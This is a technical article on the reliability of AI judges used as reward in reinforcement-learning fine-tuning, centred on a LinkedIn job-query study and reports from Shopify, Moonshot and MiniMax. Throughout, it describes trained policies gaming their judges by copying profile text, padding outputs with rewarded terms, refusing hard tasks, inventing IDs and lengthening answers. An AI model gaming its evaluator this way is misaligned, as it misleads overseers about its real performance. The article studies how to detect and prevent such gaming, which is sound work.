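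Small sets also make it hard to tell what improves a judge. Across five versions of the rubric, agreement on the 54 directories stayed between 42.6 and 46.3 per cent, a difference of two directories. Asking the judge for its reasoning before the score, with the rubric unchanged, then raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent. Wahi calls this the most effective change of the campaign. The gain of five directories in one run is weak evidence, but the change takes almost no effort to adopt.

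A calibration set becomes less reliable with use, since each round of tuning fits the prompt more closely to those particular cases. It also goes out of date. A set drawn from the SFT model's outputs contains few outputs like those the policy will write late in training. The remedy is to keep labelling new samples from later versions of the policy, especially the outputs the judge scores highest, because an exploit would appear among them.

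The labels need checking too. In another of Wahi's systems, a data-loading bug had marked some faulty contracts as compliant, so the optimiser treated the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses as errors and deleted the tax rules from its prompt.

### What makes a second judge independent

A validation judge, such as the second judge that LinkedIn used for its search queries, grades outputs without ever supplying reward. Keeping it out of training is not enough, though. If it makes the same mistakes as the training judge, an exploit that fools one will fool both. Several choices make this less likely:

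- **Another model family.** Models from one developer tend to share training data and style, and so may share blind spots.
- **Another rubric.** If a rubric forgets to forbid copying from the profile, every judge that applies it may reward copied queries.
- **Information the training judge lacks.** For the nurse's search query, this could be the list of jobs that the query returns. For a mathematics problem, it could be the known answer.

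What a developer wants from all of these is errors that do not coincide, and it is possible to measure that directly on labelled outputs. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of bad answers that the two judges pass, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share that both pass as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2$$

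Each σ is the standard deviation of one judge's errors, which is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*) for that judge. The first term is the overlap expected from independent judges, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose the training judge passes 20 per cent of bad answers:

| Bad answers the validation judge passes | Correlation ρ | Bad answers both pass | Training judge's false passes that the validation judge misses |
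|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 32% |

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, respectively. They had 15 open-weight models assess true and false claims, and used a simple classifier called a probe to read each verdict from the model's internal activations. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families than within them (8.9 per cent against 9.8). With another type of probe, it was slightly higher (8.9 per cent against 8.4). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a developer learns much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made each model. A more accurate validation judge can also help more than one from another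 family, as the last row of the table shows.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. A judge that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and if two judges both do this, they share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check found 30 to 78 per cent of the shared false acceptances in their text verdicts, depending on the dataset. It misses every case where both judges reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those verdicts are consistent.

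Swapping the order of the answers is a similar test for judges that compare two answers. Awuni and colleagues found that their judges, open models from four older families, picked a different winner after the swap in 55.4 per cent of comparisons. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent, so position was influencing the verdicts.

### How often judges err together

Models share mistakes more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. A company that replaces both of its judges with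 more accurate models may therefore get fewer errors, but the two judges may share more of those that remain.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

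Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ̄:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer in each case was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. Kohli measured the correlation between the judges' errors instead of kappa, because kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent.

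Some of this comes from disputed questions, where the majority label is debatable. But on the questions with the clearest human majorities, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes, and in a separate test where they compared chatbot answers, they were worth 2.0. By the same formula, panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, assuming annotators are interchangeable. This is a practical reason to keep some human labels even when a judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

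Studies differ on how much it helps to use judges from different model families. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel helped little compared with adding a new family, which suggests that changing the rubric alone does little to make judges independent. The 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel outperformed every judge in it, unlike most of Kohli's panels. Average correlations across families in the work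 of Gorbett and colleagues, Kohli and *SynthAVE* lie between 0.26 and 0.39, so even judges from different companies are only partly independent.

### Self-preference

Judges also tend to favour text from their own model or family, which matters when the policy is related to one of the judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers, with the models' names hidden. For each answer, they compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Comparing ranks for the same answer controls for its quality. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

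Removing the rubric left the average at 1.26, and revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced it, so hiding this information does little. The average for pairs of models from the same family was 1.27, but this includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it does not isolate a family effect. The physicians' review is incomplete, so it is also unclear whether a model's own ranking or that of the other judges is closer to expert opinion.

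*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids that last problem by using tasks that a program can check. On coding problems, 97 per cent of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when the code came from an unrelated model. A judge can therefore be very accurate on average and still make its few mistakes mainly on one model's outputs. The bias was much smaller on a benchmark of simple formatting instructions, where only two of twelve judges showed a statistically clear effect. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

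Awuni and colleagues tested only whether judges favour other models from their own family, since no judge graded its own outputs. Each of the four families' answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it per token, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent. This is consistent with judges favouring familiar text, but does not prove that familiarity causes the effect. *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency of this kind in newer models, when Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded answers for child safety.

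Judges do not always favour agents from their own model family. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to judge whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. The two judges agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs, with a kappa of 0.87, and neither was measurably more lenient towards agents from its own family. GLM-5.2, whose family had no agents in the test, agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

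One likely reason is that the judges saw how each solution scored on hidden data that the agents never had access to, and a large drop in score revealed cheating. Agreement fell on a task whose rubric made a finer distinction, allowing agents to read the test labels as long as the final solution did not use them. On that task, the judges flagged 11.7 and 21.0 per cent of runs, and kappa was 0.52. Raw agreement was still about 87 per cent because the judges flagged so few runs, so that figure alone would have hidden the problem.

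### Checks that share too much with training

Many projects test their trained policy less independently than this. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge received the source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria, while the policy received only the question. This makes the judge harder to fool with invented facts. The paper's main result is that the policy earned 71.7 per cent of the available reward on questions that were not used in training.

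The only judge the paper names is GPT-OSS-20B, which also supplied the reward. A test of this kind shows that the policy did not just memorise its training questions but, as with the word "remote", it can't reveal whether the policy exploited the judge. Using several criteria is not equivalent to using several judges because, as Bhattarai and colleagues note, splitting a score into criteria averages out independent noise but not systematic or correlated errors. They also report gains over the base model on four mathematics and science benchmarks with known answers. Those results do not depend on the judge, but the benchmarks test a different skill from writing the technical answers that the judge graded.

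A judge that played no part in training may still be related to the models it compares. In *PersonalPlan*, Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan programming lessons with a reward based entirely on coded rules, so the policy had no judge to exploit. They then had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compare its lessons with those of other systems. But the example plans for SFT came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two of the judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also competitors, and both beat the new model. Self-preference could therefore have favored either the new model or its competitors, and Wen and colleagues leave a check against human raters to future work.

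### Accuracy before training and during it

Even a large, fresh calibration set and an independent second judge can only test a judge on outputs from before a policy was optimised against it. Suppose a judge is wrong only about queries that contain "remote", and the SFT model writes the word in 5 per cent of its queries, so the judge is 95 per cent accurate on that model's outputs. If training then raises the share of queries with the word to 99.9 per cent, as the KL optimum does at a β of 0.05, the judge is right about only one query in a thousand, although its accuracy on the fixed set is still 95 per cent.

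Comparisons between judges can mislead in the same way. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that a reward model's accuracy on fixed outputs may not match its usefulness in reinforcement learning or in picking the best of several answers. For example, of the two reward models that Lee and colleagues compared, the one that agreed less often with people produced the better policy.

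Wahi found that an optimiser can quickly reach outputs that a judge scores unreliably, even without changing a policy's weights. The judge checked whether an agent's explanations of contract faults matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent got no better at finding faults.

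## LinkedIn's job-search system, a measured case

Wahi's optimiser exploited a judge by rewriting a prompt. In a June 2026 study of search queries, Liu, Liu and colleagues at LinkedIn trained a model's weights against one judge and then had a second judge grade the results. This let them measure how far the first judge overstated the progress.

More than 80 per cent of job queries on LinkedIn contain three keywords or fewer, according to *Policy-Grounded Dynamic Facet Suggestions for Job Search* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine in which one component turns the query into structured signals, a second retrieves candidate jobs, and a small language model re-ranks the top 250.

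A profile contains far more about a person than two or three words can, so the query team trained a model to write the query from the profile. They wanted the query to be portable, meaning it keeps the qualifications and drops whatever identifies one person. For the intensive-care nurse in the running example, a portable query would be "senior critical care nurse" rather than "nurse leeds general infirmary".

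### The reward and the two judges

The policy has 1.7 billion parameters and the training judge has 8 billion. After SFT, the team trained policies with GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++, which scales advantages by the spread of rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group.

The reward program first checks the output's format, then checks whether the query copies six consecutive words or a date range from the profile. This second check is the reward floor. An output that fails either check gets −1, and only queries that pass both go to the judge, which grades them with a five-part rubric. The judge's grade therefore can't affect the score of a copied query, and scoring that query doesn't require a model call.

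The team added the floor because policies had learned to copy from the profile and the judge had rewarded them for it. The judge probably did so because a copied phrase always matches the profile, and matching the profile is a large part of what makes a query good. A judge can easily miss that the phrase would suit nobody else.

LinkedIn had used a similar rule before. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the same size to summarise members' profiles and activity. A larger model used each summary to predict how the member had responded to particular job postings, and the reward depended on whether the prediction matched the logs. The policy began adding a paragraph of hints for the larger model, such as a list of jobs the member might like, so the researchers gave a reward of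 −1 to any summary with more than one paragraph.

An early version of the query team's rubric failed differently, placing 82.7 per cent of outputs in its lowest tier. Suppose the policy writes four queries for each profile, and each independently has an 82.7 per cent chance of landing in that tier. In 47 per cent of groups, all four queries then tie at the bottom, and the policy learns nothing from them. In another 39 per cent, exactly one query scores above the lowest tier. GRPO gives that query an advantage of 1.73 regardless of its margin, so if the judge scored it too high by mistake, that mistake determines the direction of the update. Queries for the same profile probably succeed or fail together, which would make ties more common.

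A separate experiment suggests that such harsh grading encourages exploitation. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with other models judging whether each answer matched the known one. Some judges accepted junk, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They ran 12 pairs of training runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in the difficulty of the problems. In seven pairs, the policy learned to exploit the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy ones. On hard problems, accepted junk was often the only rewarded answer in its group, and it received about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy problems. A rubric that puts four in five outputs at the bottom of its scale makes most profiles hard problems in this sense.

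The validation judge has 70 billion parameters and comes from another model family. Its rubric has a sixth criterion that no policy was trained on. It is fairly independent by the standards of the previous section, since its model and instructions both differ from the training judge's. Like the training judge, though, it grades the text of the query and not the jobs the query finds.

### Results on the two judges

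The table gives the SFT model's score from each judge, and then the changes that training with GRPO made to it:

| | Training judge | Validation judge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model's score | 0.282 | 0.595 |
| Change after GRPO without the floor | +0.092 | −0.036 |
| Change after GRPO with the floor | +0.265 | +0.111 |
| Difference made by the floor | +0.173 | +0.147 |

By the training judge's scores, GRPO without the floor was a modest success. The validation judge scored the same policy below the SFT model, so by that measure reinforcement learning had made the model worse. A developer with only the training judge would have had no reason to suspect this.

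With the floor, both judges' scores improved, but the training judge's gain was 2.4 times as large (0.265 against 0.111). The query team calls this ratio the inflation of the training judge. RLOO and REINFORCE++ did about as well without a floor as GRPO did with one.

The bottom row of the table is odd. If the training judge overrated copied queries, then forbidding them should have cost the policy some of that judge's approval. Instead the judge scored the policy with the floor 0.173 higher. A rule that only forbids outputs can't raise the best average score that a judge would give, so GRPO without the floor must have stopped well short of what the training judge would have rewarded most. (This assumes that the scores are the judge's own grades. If they include the −1 for copied queries, the comparison doesn't show what the judge preferred.)

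One possible explanation is that copying was easy to find and scored slightly better than the other queries in its group. GRPO would have reinforced it strongly despite the small margin. Once most rollouts for a profile were copies with the same grade, they would have provided little training signal, even if a different kind of query would have scored higher. If so, the floor corrected the judge's error and also kept the policy exploring.

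### What the 2.4-fold figure measures

The 2.4 gap between the two judges' scores does not necessarily measure how much the policy exploited its judge. The judges differ in size, family and rubric, and any one of these differences could produce a gap without exploitation.

The sixth criterion, which only the validation judge uses, could by itself make the training gain larger than the validation gain. Suppose each judge's score is the average over its criteria, and the policy improves equally on the five it was trained on and not at all on the sixth. If the two judges' scores matched on the five shared criteria, the validation gain would be five sixths of the training gain. That inflation of 1.2 would not be reward hacking, because the policy did get better at what it was trained to do. The team could separate the effect of the rubric from that of the judge model without any new training,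 by having each judge grade the same queries with the other's rubric.

The two judges also started from different places. If 1 is the highest possible score on both scales, the SFT model had 0.405 left to gain from the validation judge and 0.718 from the training judge. GRPO with the floor closed 27 per cent of the distance on the first scale and 37 per cent on the second:

$$\frac{0.265 / 0.718}{0.111 / 0.405} \approx \frac{0.37}{0.27} \approx 1.35$$

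Measured this way, the inflation is 1.35-fold. This figure isn't the correct one either, since a perfect score may be impossible for many profiles and there is no evidence that a point means the same on both judges' scales. But the gap between 1.35 and 2.4 makes the larger number unreliable for other systems, so dividing a gain reported elsewhere by 2.4 is not a sound way to estimate the real one.

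The result for GRPO without the floor is more robust because the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions, which a difference in scale can't explain. The sixth criterion could still explain some of the disagreement if copied queries score especially badly on it. In that case, the validation judge would have detected a fault that the training rubric didn't cover, which is also useful.

### How often the floor could apply

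The queries in the study average about 17 characters, or two or three words. A six-word query is typically about twice as long. For example, "easy apply remote data entry clerk", a LinkedIn job-search query from *A Unified Structured Query Understanding Framework for Industrial Semantic Search* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), has 34 characters. Liu, Yao and colleagues also found that US queries from 2025 had a median of two words and a 90th percentile of three to five, depending on the search product and membership type. Fewer than one typed query in ten would therefore be long enough to break the six-word rule, even if users had copied every query straight from a profile.

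This is a reason to doubt that the rule could have caused a difference of 0.147, but the difference doesn't require much copying. Suppose the validation judge also scores from −1 to 1 and gives copied queries the lowest score, and the other queries are equally good with and without the floor. GRPO without the floor would then score 0.147 lower if it copied in about 9 per cent of its queries. If the copies are 34 characters long, they would add only about 1.5 characters to an average of 17. If the judge gave copied queries 0 instead, the policy would have had to copy in about 21 per cent of its queries, and the average would rise by 3.5 characters. A short average is therefore compatible with enough copying to explain the result, though it rules out a policy that copies six words nearly every time.

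The policy also has to come across the trick, which is hard if it rarely writes six words. Lyu and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how rare is too rare. They defined the exposure of each junk pattern as the rate at which the starting policy produced it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. Natural rates were far too low for any pattern to spread in their runs, so they planted the patterns in the SFT data at different doses. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of those runs.

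In the main runs, no pattern spread within 300 steps if it started with fewer than about two rewarded examples per step, out of 256 rollouts. In three other runs, each with two planted patterns, one that started below that level did spread, but only after the other had. The patterns that spread first in the main runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they spread. LinkedIn trained for about 1,600 steps. If its batches were the same size and the judge overrated 80 per cent of copied queries, a starting policy that copied in one query out of 650 would collect about 500 rewards for copying during training. Training would also make copying more common, so a lower starting rate could be enough for copying to spread.

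This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. LinkedIn's judge gives grades, whereas the mathematics judges gave verdicts, and the starting rate of cheating doesn't always predict how quickly it spreads. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that on coding tasks, a policy that cheated more often before training could take longer to reach the point where half of its rollouts cheated. Changing the learning rate, prompt order or number of rollouts also moved that point. Still, the calculation suggests that copying could have started from a very small number of long queries.

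It also suggests another reason why RLOO and REINFORCE++ needed no floor. If chance or some early reward led their policies to write slightly shorter queries, six-word copies might have become too rare to spread. Their resistance would then have come from query length, not from how the algorithms calculate advantages.

The date rule may also have had a larger effect than its place in the description suggests, since "2018–2021" takes up only nine characters. A count of how often each rule applied at each stage of training would answer most of these questions, and any team that uses a floor can record one with very little extra work. The same log should include a sample of near misses, such as "Leeds general infirmary", which is copied from the nurse's profile and identifies the employer but breaks neither rule.

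### Whether GRPO was the problem

The query team concludes that the rules in the reward matter a great deal and that the choice of algorithm hardly matters, but also that GRPO is unusually easy to mislead. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. In the team's own experiment, replacing GRPO with RLOO solved the problem about as well as adding the floor did, so the choice of algorithm mattered as much as the rule.

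The second conclusion would be more valuable to developers than the first if it were true in general, because a more robust algorithm, unlike a floor, would offer some protection against unnoticed errors.

Some evidence supports the team's proposed mechanism, in which GRPO magnifies small, spurious differences in reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing GRPO's division by the spread of rewards within each group improved results when a reward model supplied finely graded, noisy scores, but made little difference on mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1. The query team did not run the most direct test, which would have been GRPO without the division.

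But GRPO isn't always the most vulnerable algorithm. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately absurd reward to train models that answer questions about images. The reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for any other response. After RLOO, 67 to 68 per cent of outputs counted as reward hacking, compared with 48 to 53 per cent after GRPO. For DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the share fell from 67 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 46 per cent at 8 billion. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a developer is unsure of the reward, the opposite of what the LinkedIn result would suggest.

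The same arithmetic can explain both findings. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which enlarges small errors and shrinks large ones. If one rollout in a group of four earns the +5 and the others earn −1, RLOO gives that rollout an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it 1.73. If LinkedIn's judge instead overrates one of four otherwise equal queries by one grade, which adds 0.5 to its reward, RLOO gives that query an advantage of 0.5, while GRPO again gives 1.73. GRPO also learned the slowest in Yao and colleagues' runs, so some of its apparent resistance may come from having learned less overall.

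LinkedIn's rewards range from −1 to 1, so the largest possible margin is 2. Even at that margin, RLOO can give a lone error only slightly more weight than GRPO does, and at smaller margins it usually gives much less. A developer whose judge gives bounded grades and makes frequent small mistakes therefore has some reason to prefer RLOO, unless the reward includes a rare and very large bonus.

### Repeated runs

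The biggest weakness in the study's comparison of algorithms is that it reports only one training run for each condition. Two runs with otherwise identical settings can produce different policies because the random seed affects the order of the data and which rollouts the policy samples. Resampling the test profiles gives an error bar for one finished policy, but it can't measure how much the policy would vary between runs.

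Changing only the random seed can shift fine-tuning results by more than the error bar usually reported in papers. One project, described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeated its fine-tuning with different seeds and found about twice as much variation as that error bar shows.

The most relevant figures on reward hacking come from Deng and colleagues, who recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. Each of eight training recipes had ten runs that differed only in the seed. They repeatedly split the ten into two sets of five and used the median of one set to predict when cheating would take over in the other. The prediction was off by 24 per cent on average. When they ranked the eight recipes by how long training ran before cheating took over, the rankings from the two sets had a correlation of only 0.67. Since five runs per recipe give such an unsteady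 ranking, one run each for GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ is little evidence of which is safest. Search queries may behave differently from code, but the query team would need repeated runs to show it.

The score from the validation judge fell by only 0.036, so a second run might show no change or a slight gain. Even then, the training judge's scores would have shown an improvement where the validation judge's showed little or none. The floor's effect of 0.147 is four times as large and more likely to appear again in a second run.

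This case shows that training on an ordinary company task, with a sensible rubric and a competent team, can produce a policy that the training judge scores above the SFT model and a larger judge scores below it. That alone gives other developers reason to pay for a second judge. A single study, however careful, can't establish how often this happens or how large the gap usually is.

### Checks against people and search results

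Both sets of scores come from models. The study reports no human grading of the queries, so it is unclear whether people would agree with the training judge or the validation judge when the two differ. The larger model is probably more reliable, but it could have its own biases, such as favoring longer or more formal queries.

Other LinkedIn teams have checked their judges against people. The judge that Liu, Yao and colleagues used for structured readings of search queries agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.77 on about 300,000 samples, compared with 0.83 between human experts. Borisyuk and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, counting near misses as partial agreement, for an 8-billion-parameter judge of how relevant a result is to a query. Neither figure applies to the judges of portable queries, which use a different rubric on a different kind of text, but these results show that the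 company has the labels and the routine for such a check.

A small survey would also have helped. Arora and colleagues asked 20 LinkedIn employees to rate the summaries that their policy had written about them. The summaries averaged 4.0 out of 5 for how well they captured what the employees were looking for and 4.05 for factual accuracy. Twenty volunteers from one company are a weak sample, but each knew firsthand whether the summary was right, which no judge could. Showing people the query written from their own profile would be just as easy.

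The study also has no live test, unlike the other LinkedIn projects. Liu, Yao and colleagues split traffic evenly between their old and new systems for 14 days and could detect a rise of 0.49 per cent in successful applications and saved jobs. Arora and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also ran live comparisons. A query writer succeeds when the member finds suitable jobs, but both judges grade something several steps earlier.

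The query team could cover part of that distance without involving any members. When Xu and colleagues built a list of suggested search terms, they added each candidate to a typical query, ran it through LinkedIn's own search engine, and kept the term only if the search returned enough jobs. The query team could do the same with its generated queries and then have a relevance judge compare the jobs with the profile. A judge given only text might score a query with a copied employer name highly, but the list of jobs would show whether the name had narrowed the search to one hospital.

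Even this would not fully replace a live test. After Xu and colleagues launched their suggestions, members began sending longer queries that combined several requirements, and the models further down the search system sometimes returned less relevant results until they adapted. A policy that writes queries for many members would change the mix of queries in the same way, and grading queries one at a time cannot reveal that effect.

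## Company reports on rules, gates and length controls

LinkedIn's study is unusual because a second judge graded policies trained with and without a reward floor. Other developers who use such rules mostly describe what they built and report that it helped. They choose what to publish, often with a product launch, and few trained a comparison model without the rule. A company has little reason to invent an exploit, so these reports are good evidence that one happened, but they are weak evidence that a particular fix stopped it.

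### Shopify's gated rewards

Shopify's assistant Sidekick helps merchants run their online shops. For example, if a merchant asks which customers are from Toronto, Sidekick writes a filter to find them. McNamara, Lafferty and Garner described how Sidekick was trained in *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, a conference talk in July 2025, and Shopify later published a written account.

At least three product experts labelled real conversations on several criteria. The team raised the judges' Cohen's kappa with the human labels from 0.02 to 0.61 by rewriting their prompts. The kappa between the humans was 0.69, which the team treated as the ceiling for a judge.

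The team then trained the policy using GRPO and a gated reward. Code checks whether an output has valid syntax and fits the schema, which defines the fields and values that the shop's database accepts. Judges assess whether the output does what the merchant asked. In its simplest form, a gated reward multiplies the judge's score *J* by the result of each check:

$$R(x,y) = J(x,y)\prod_k c_k(y)$$

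Each *c* is 1 if the output passes that check and 0 if it fails. An unusable filter therefore gets no reward, whatever score the judge gives it. If the checks only added points to the judge's score, a plausible but broken filter could still get most of the reward.

The policy still exploited this reward in three ways. On difficult tasks, it explained why it couldn't help instead of trying. It used customer tags, which are free-text labels, in place of the proper fields. For example, when a merchant asked for customers whose status was enabled, it filtered for customers with the tag "enabled". It also invented IDs and used values that a field didn't allow.

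These exploits need different fixes. The tag filter has valid syntax and uses a real field, so only a judge that compares it with the request can catch it. An invented ID can look like a real one, so code has to check it against the shop's data. A refusal contains no filter, so the code has nothing to reject.

Shopify updated the validators and the judges to recognise these failures. Syntax validation accuracy rose from about 93 to about 99 per cent, and the judges' average correlation, presumably with human labels, rose from 0.66 to 0.75. If this is a linear correlation, the judges' scores account for 56 per cent of the variation in the human labels (0.75 squared), so a policy could still have many judging errors to exploit.

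After these repairs, the policy matched the SFT model in the quality of whole conversations, so reinforcement learning brought no gain by this measure. Shopify calls this the most important result of the repairs, which suggests that the policy had been worse than the SFT model before them. The company also lists using its production judges during training as future work, so the judges with a kappa of 0.61 may not have supplied the reward.

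In a later report, Shopify describes using SFT alone to train an agent that builds automated workflows for merchants. The fine-tuned model matched the existing agent on offline benchmarks, which included 300 hand-written examples. But when Shopify gave it 1 per cent of live traffic, merchants switched on its workflows 35 per cent less often than the existing agent's. The benchmarks had left out common requests, such as editing an existing workflow.

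The team then built a new judge, tuned it on human annotations of hundreds of conversations, and used it to choose training examples from live traffic. Each week, the team adds conversations to the training data if the judge scores them highly and the merchant switched on the workflow. Shopify says this closed the gap in two weeks. This selection can still teach the model the judge's biases, though probably more slowly than reinforcement learning would. The merchant's action provides a second check.

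Changing the output format reduced invalid outputs in this project without any penalty. Shopify stores workflows in its own data format, which the model had rarely seen in pretraining. The team had the model write Python instead and converted the result automatically. With the same training data, syntactic correctness rose by 22 percentage points and semantic correctness by 13. Shopify now plans to build a simulated environment for reinforcement learning in which code can check workflows.

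### What a strict gate encourages

Refusing is a predictable response to a strict gate. Suppose that on a hard request only one attempt in five passes the checks, the judge scores each passing attempt 0.8, and failed attempts earn zero. Trying then earns 0.16 on average. A polite explanation of why the request is impossible always passes, so it earns more than trying if the judge scores it above 0.16. Making the checks stricter lowers the reward for trying but not for refusing. To prevent this, the judge has to give unjustified refusals almost nothing, which requires it to distinguish possible requests from impossible ones.

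A gate can also encourage short answers. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) studied a reward that an answer earns only if evidence supports every claim in it. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being supported, an answer with 3 claims passes 86 per cent of the time, and one with 20 passes 36 per cent. The policy can therefore raise its reward by saying less, and in one setting its answers shrank sharply early in training. The researchers added a penalty for short answers to prevent this. Rewarding answers for covering required content also counteracts it, but that reward alone does not discourage unsupported claims.

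A full gate also produces a tied group whenever every output fails it, a problem that a partial gate avoids. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a reward that combines a rubric with a check of the final answer. The reward generally exceeds 0.5 only if the final answer is correct, but wrong answers can still earn different amounts below 0.5, so the policy can learn from a group with no correct answers. When a plain generative judge supplied the reward, the average reward was high but performance got worse.

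Gates have become standard advice. Amazon sells reinforcement learning with AI judges as a service, and AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge* explains how to use it with the company's Nova models. According to a summary by AWS News (2026), the guide recommends combining judges with format and safety checks and aligning the reward with production metrics. This vendor recommendation is evidence of common practice, not of how well gates work.

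### Rubrics that forbid a known trick

Code can't detect every trick, so some developers write prohibitions into the judge's rubric. Moonshot AI did this for its model Kimi K2, which compared pairs of its own outputs to produce the reward for open-ended tasks. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two rules meant to eliminate reward hacking. A response must not begin by praising the user or the question, and it must not state why it is good or how it met the request. Such self-assessment may persuade a judge without helping the user.

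For tasks with detailed instructions, Moonshot uses code to check requirements such as length and a judge to assess subtler ones. It added what it calls a hack-check layer to catch outputs containing false claims that an instruction was followed.

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubric may make the model sound more certain than it should, because the rules discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and the rubric favours a single clear answer. The ban on opening praise is narrow. It doesn't cover a compliment in the second sentence, which a vaguer criterion about flattery and tone would have to catch.

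Moonshot also kept training the judge as the policy changed, using the policy's newest outputs on tasks with checkable answers. The judge could therefore learn from known results and was not limited to early outputs. However, learning to recognise a correct mathematical solution may not make a judge better at spotting flattery in an essay, and Moonshot does not report measuring how much carried over. Because the same model serves as policy and judge, the two may also share errors, and the judge may favour its own outputs.

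The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes judges with several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, meant to keep the policy from overfitting to one set of preferences. The report does not compare this approach with using a single rubric.

### A judge's preference for length

Longer answers were an important source of unearned reward even before AI judges became common. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) grouped outputs by length into 20-token bands and, within each band, compared the rewards of SFT models with those of models trained further with PPO. The gains within bands were much smaller than the overall gains, so much of the apparent improvement came from writing more. Training with a reward for length alone did about as well as training with the reward model. A developer can run the same within-band comparison on an AI judge's scores without further training.

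MiniMax, another Chinese developer, found that its generative judge preferred long answers to concise ones that might have been better. Before training the policy, the team tried to fix this by giving the judge training examples with more varied lengths and quality, adding adversarial examples, and changing the judge's architecture. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that these measures often failed to prevent the bias from affecting reinforcement learning.

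The team therefore monitored training for outputs that grew longer without improving task success or the depth of reasoning. When this happened, the team recalibrated the judge immediately. It also clipped and normalised rewards to reduce the influence of superficial features such as length.

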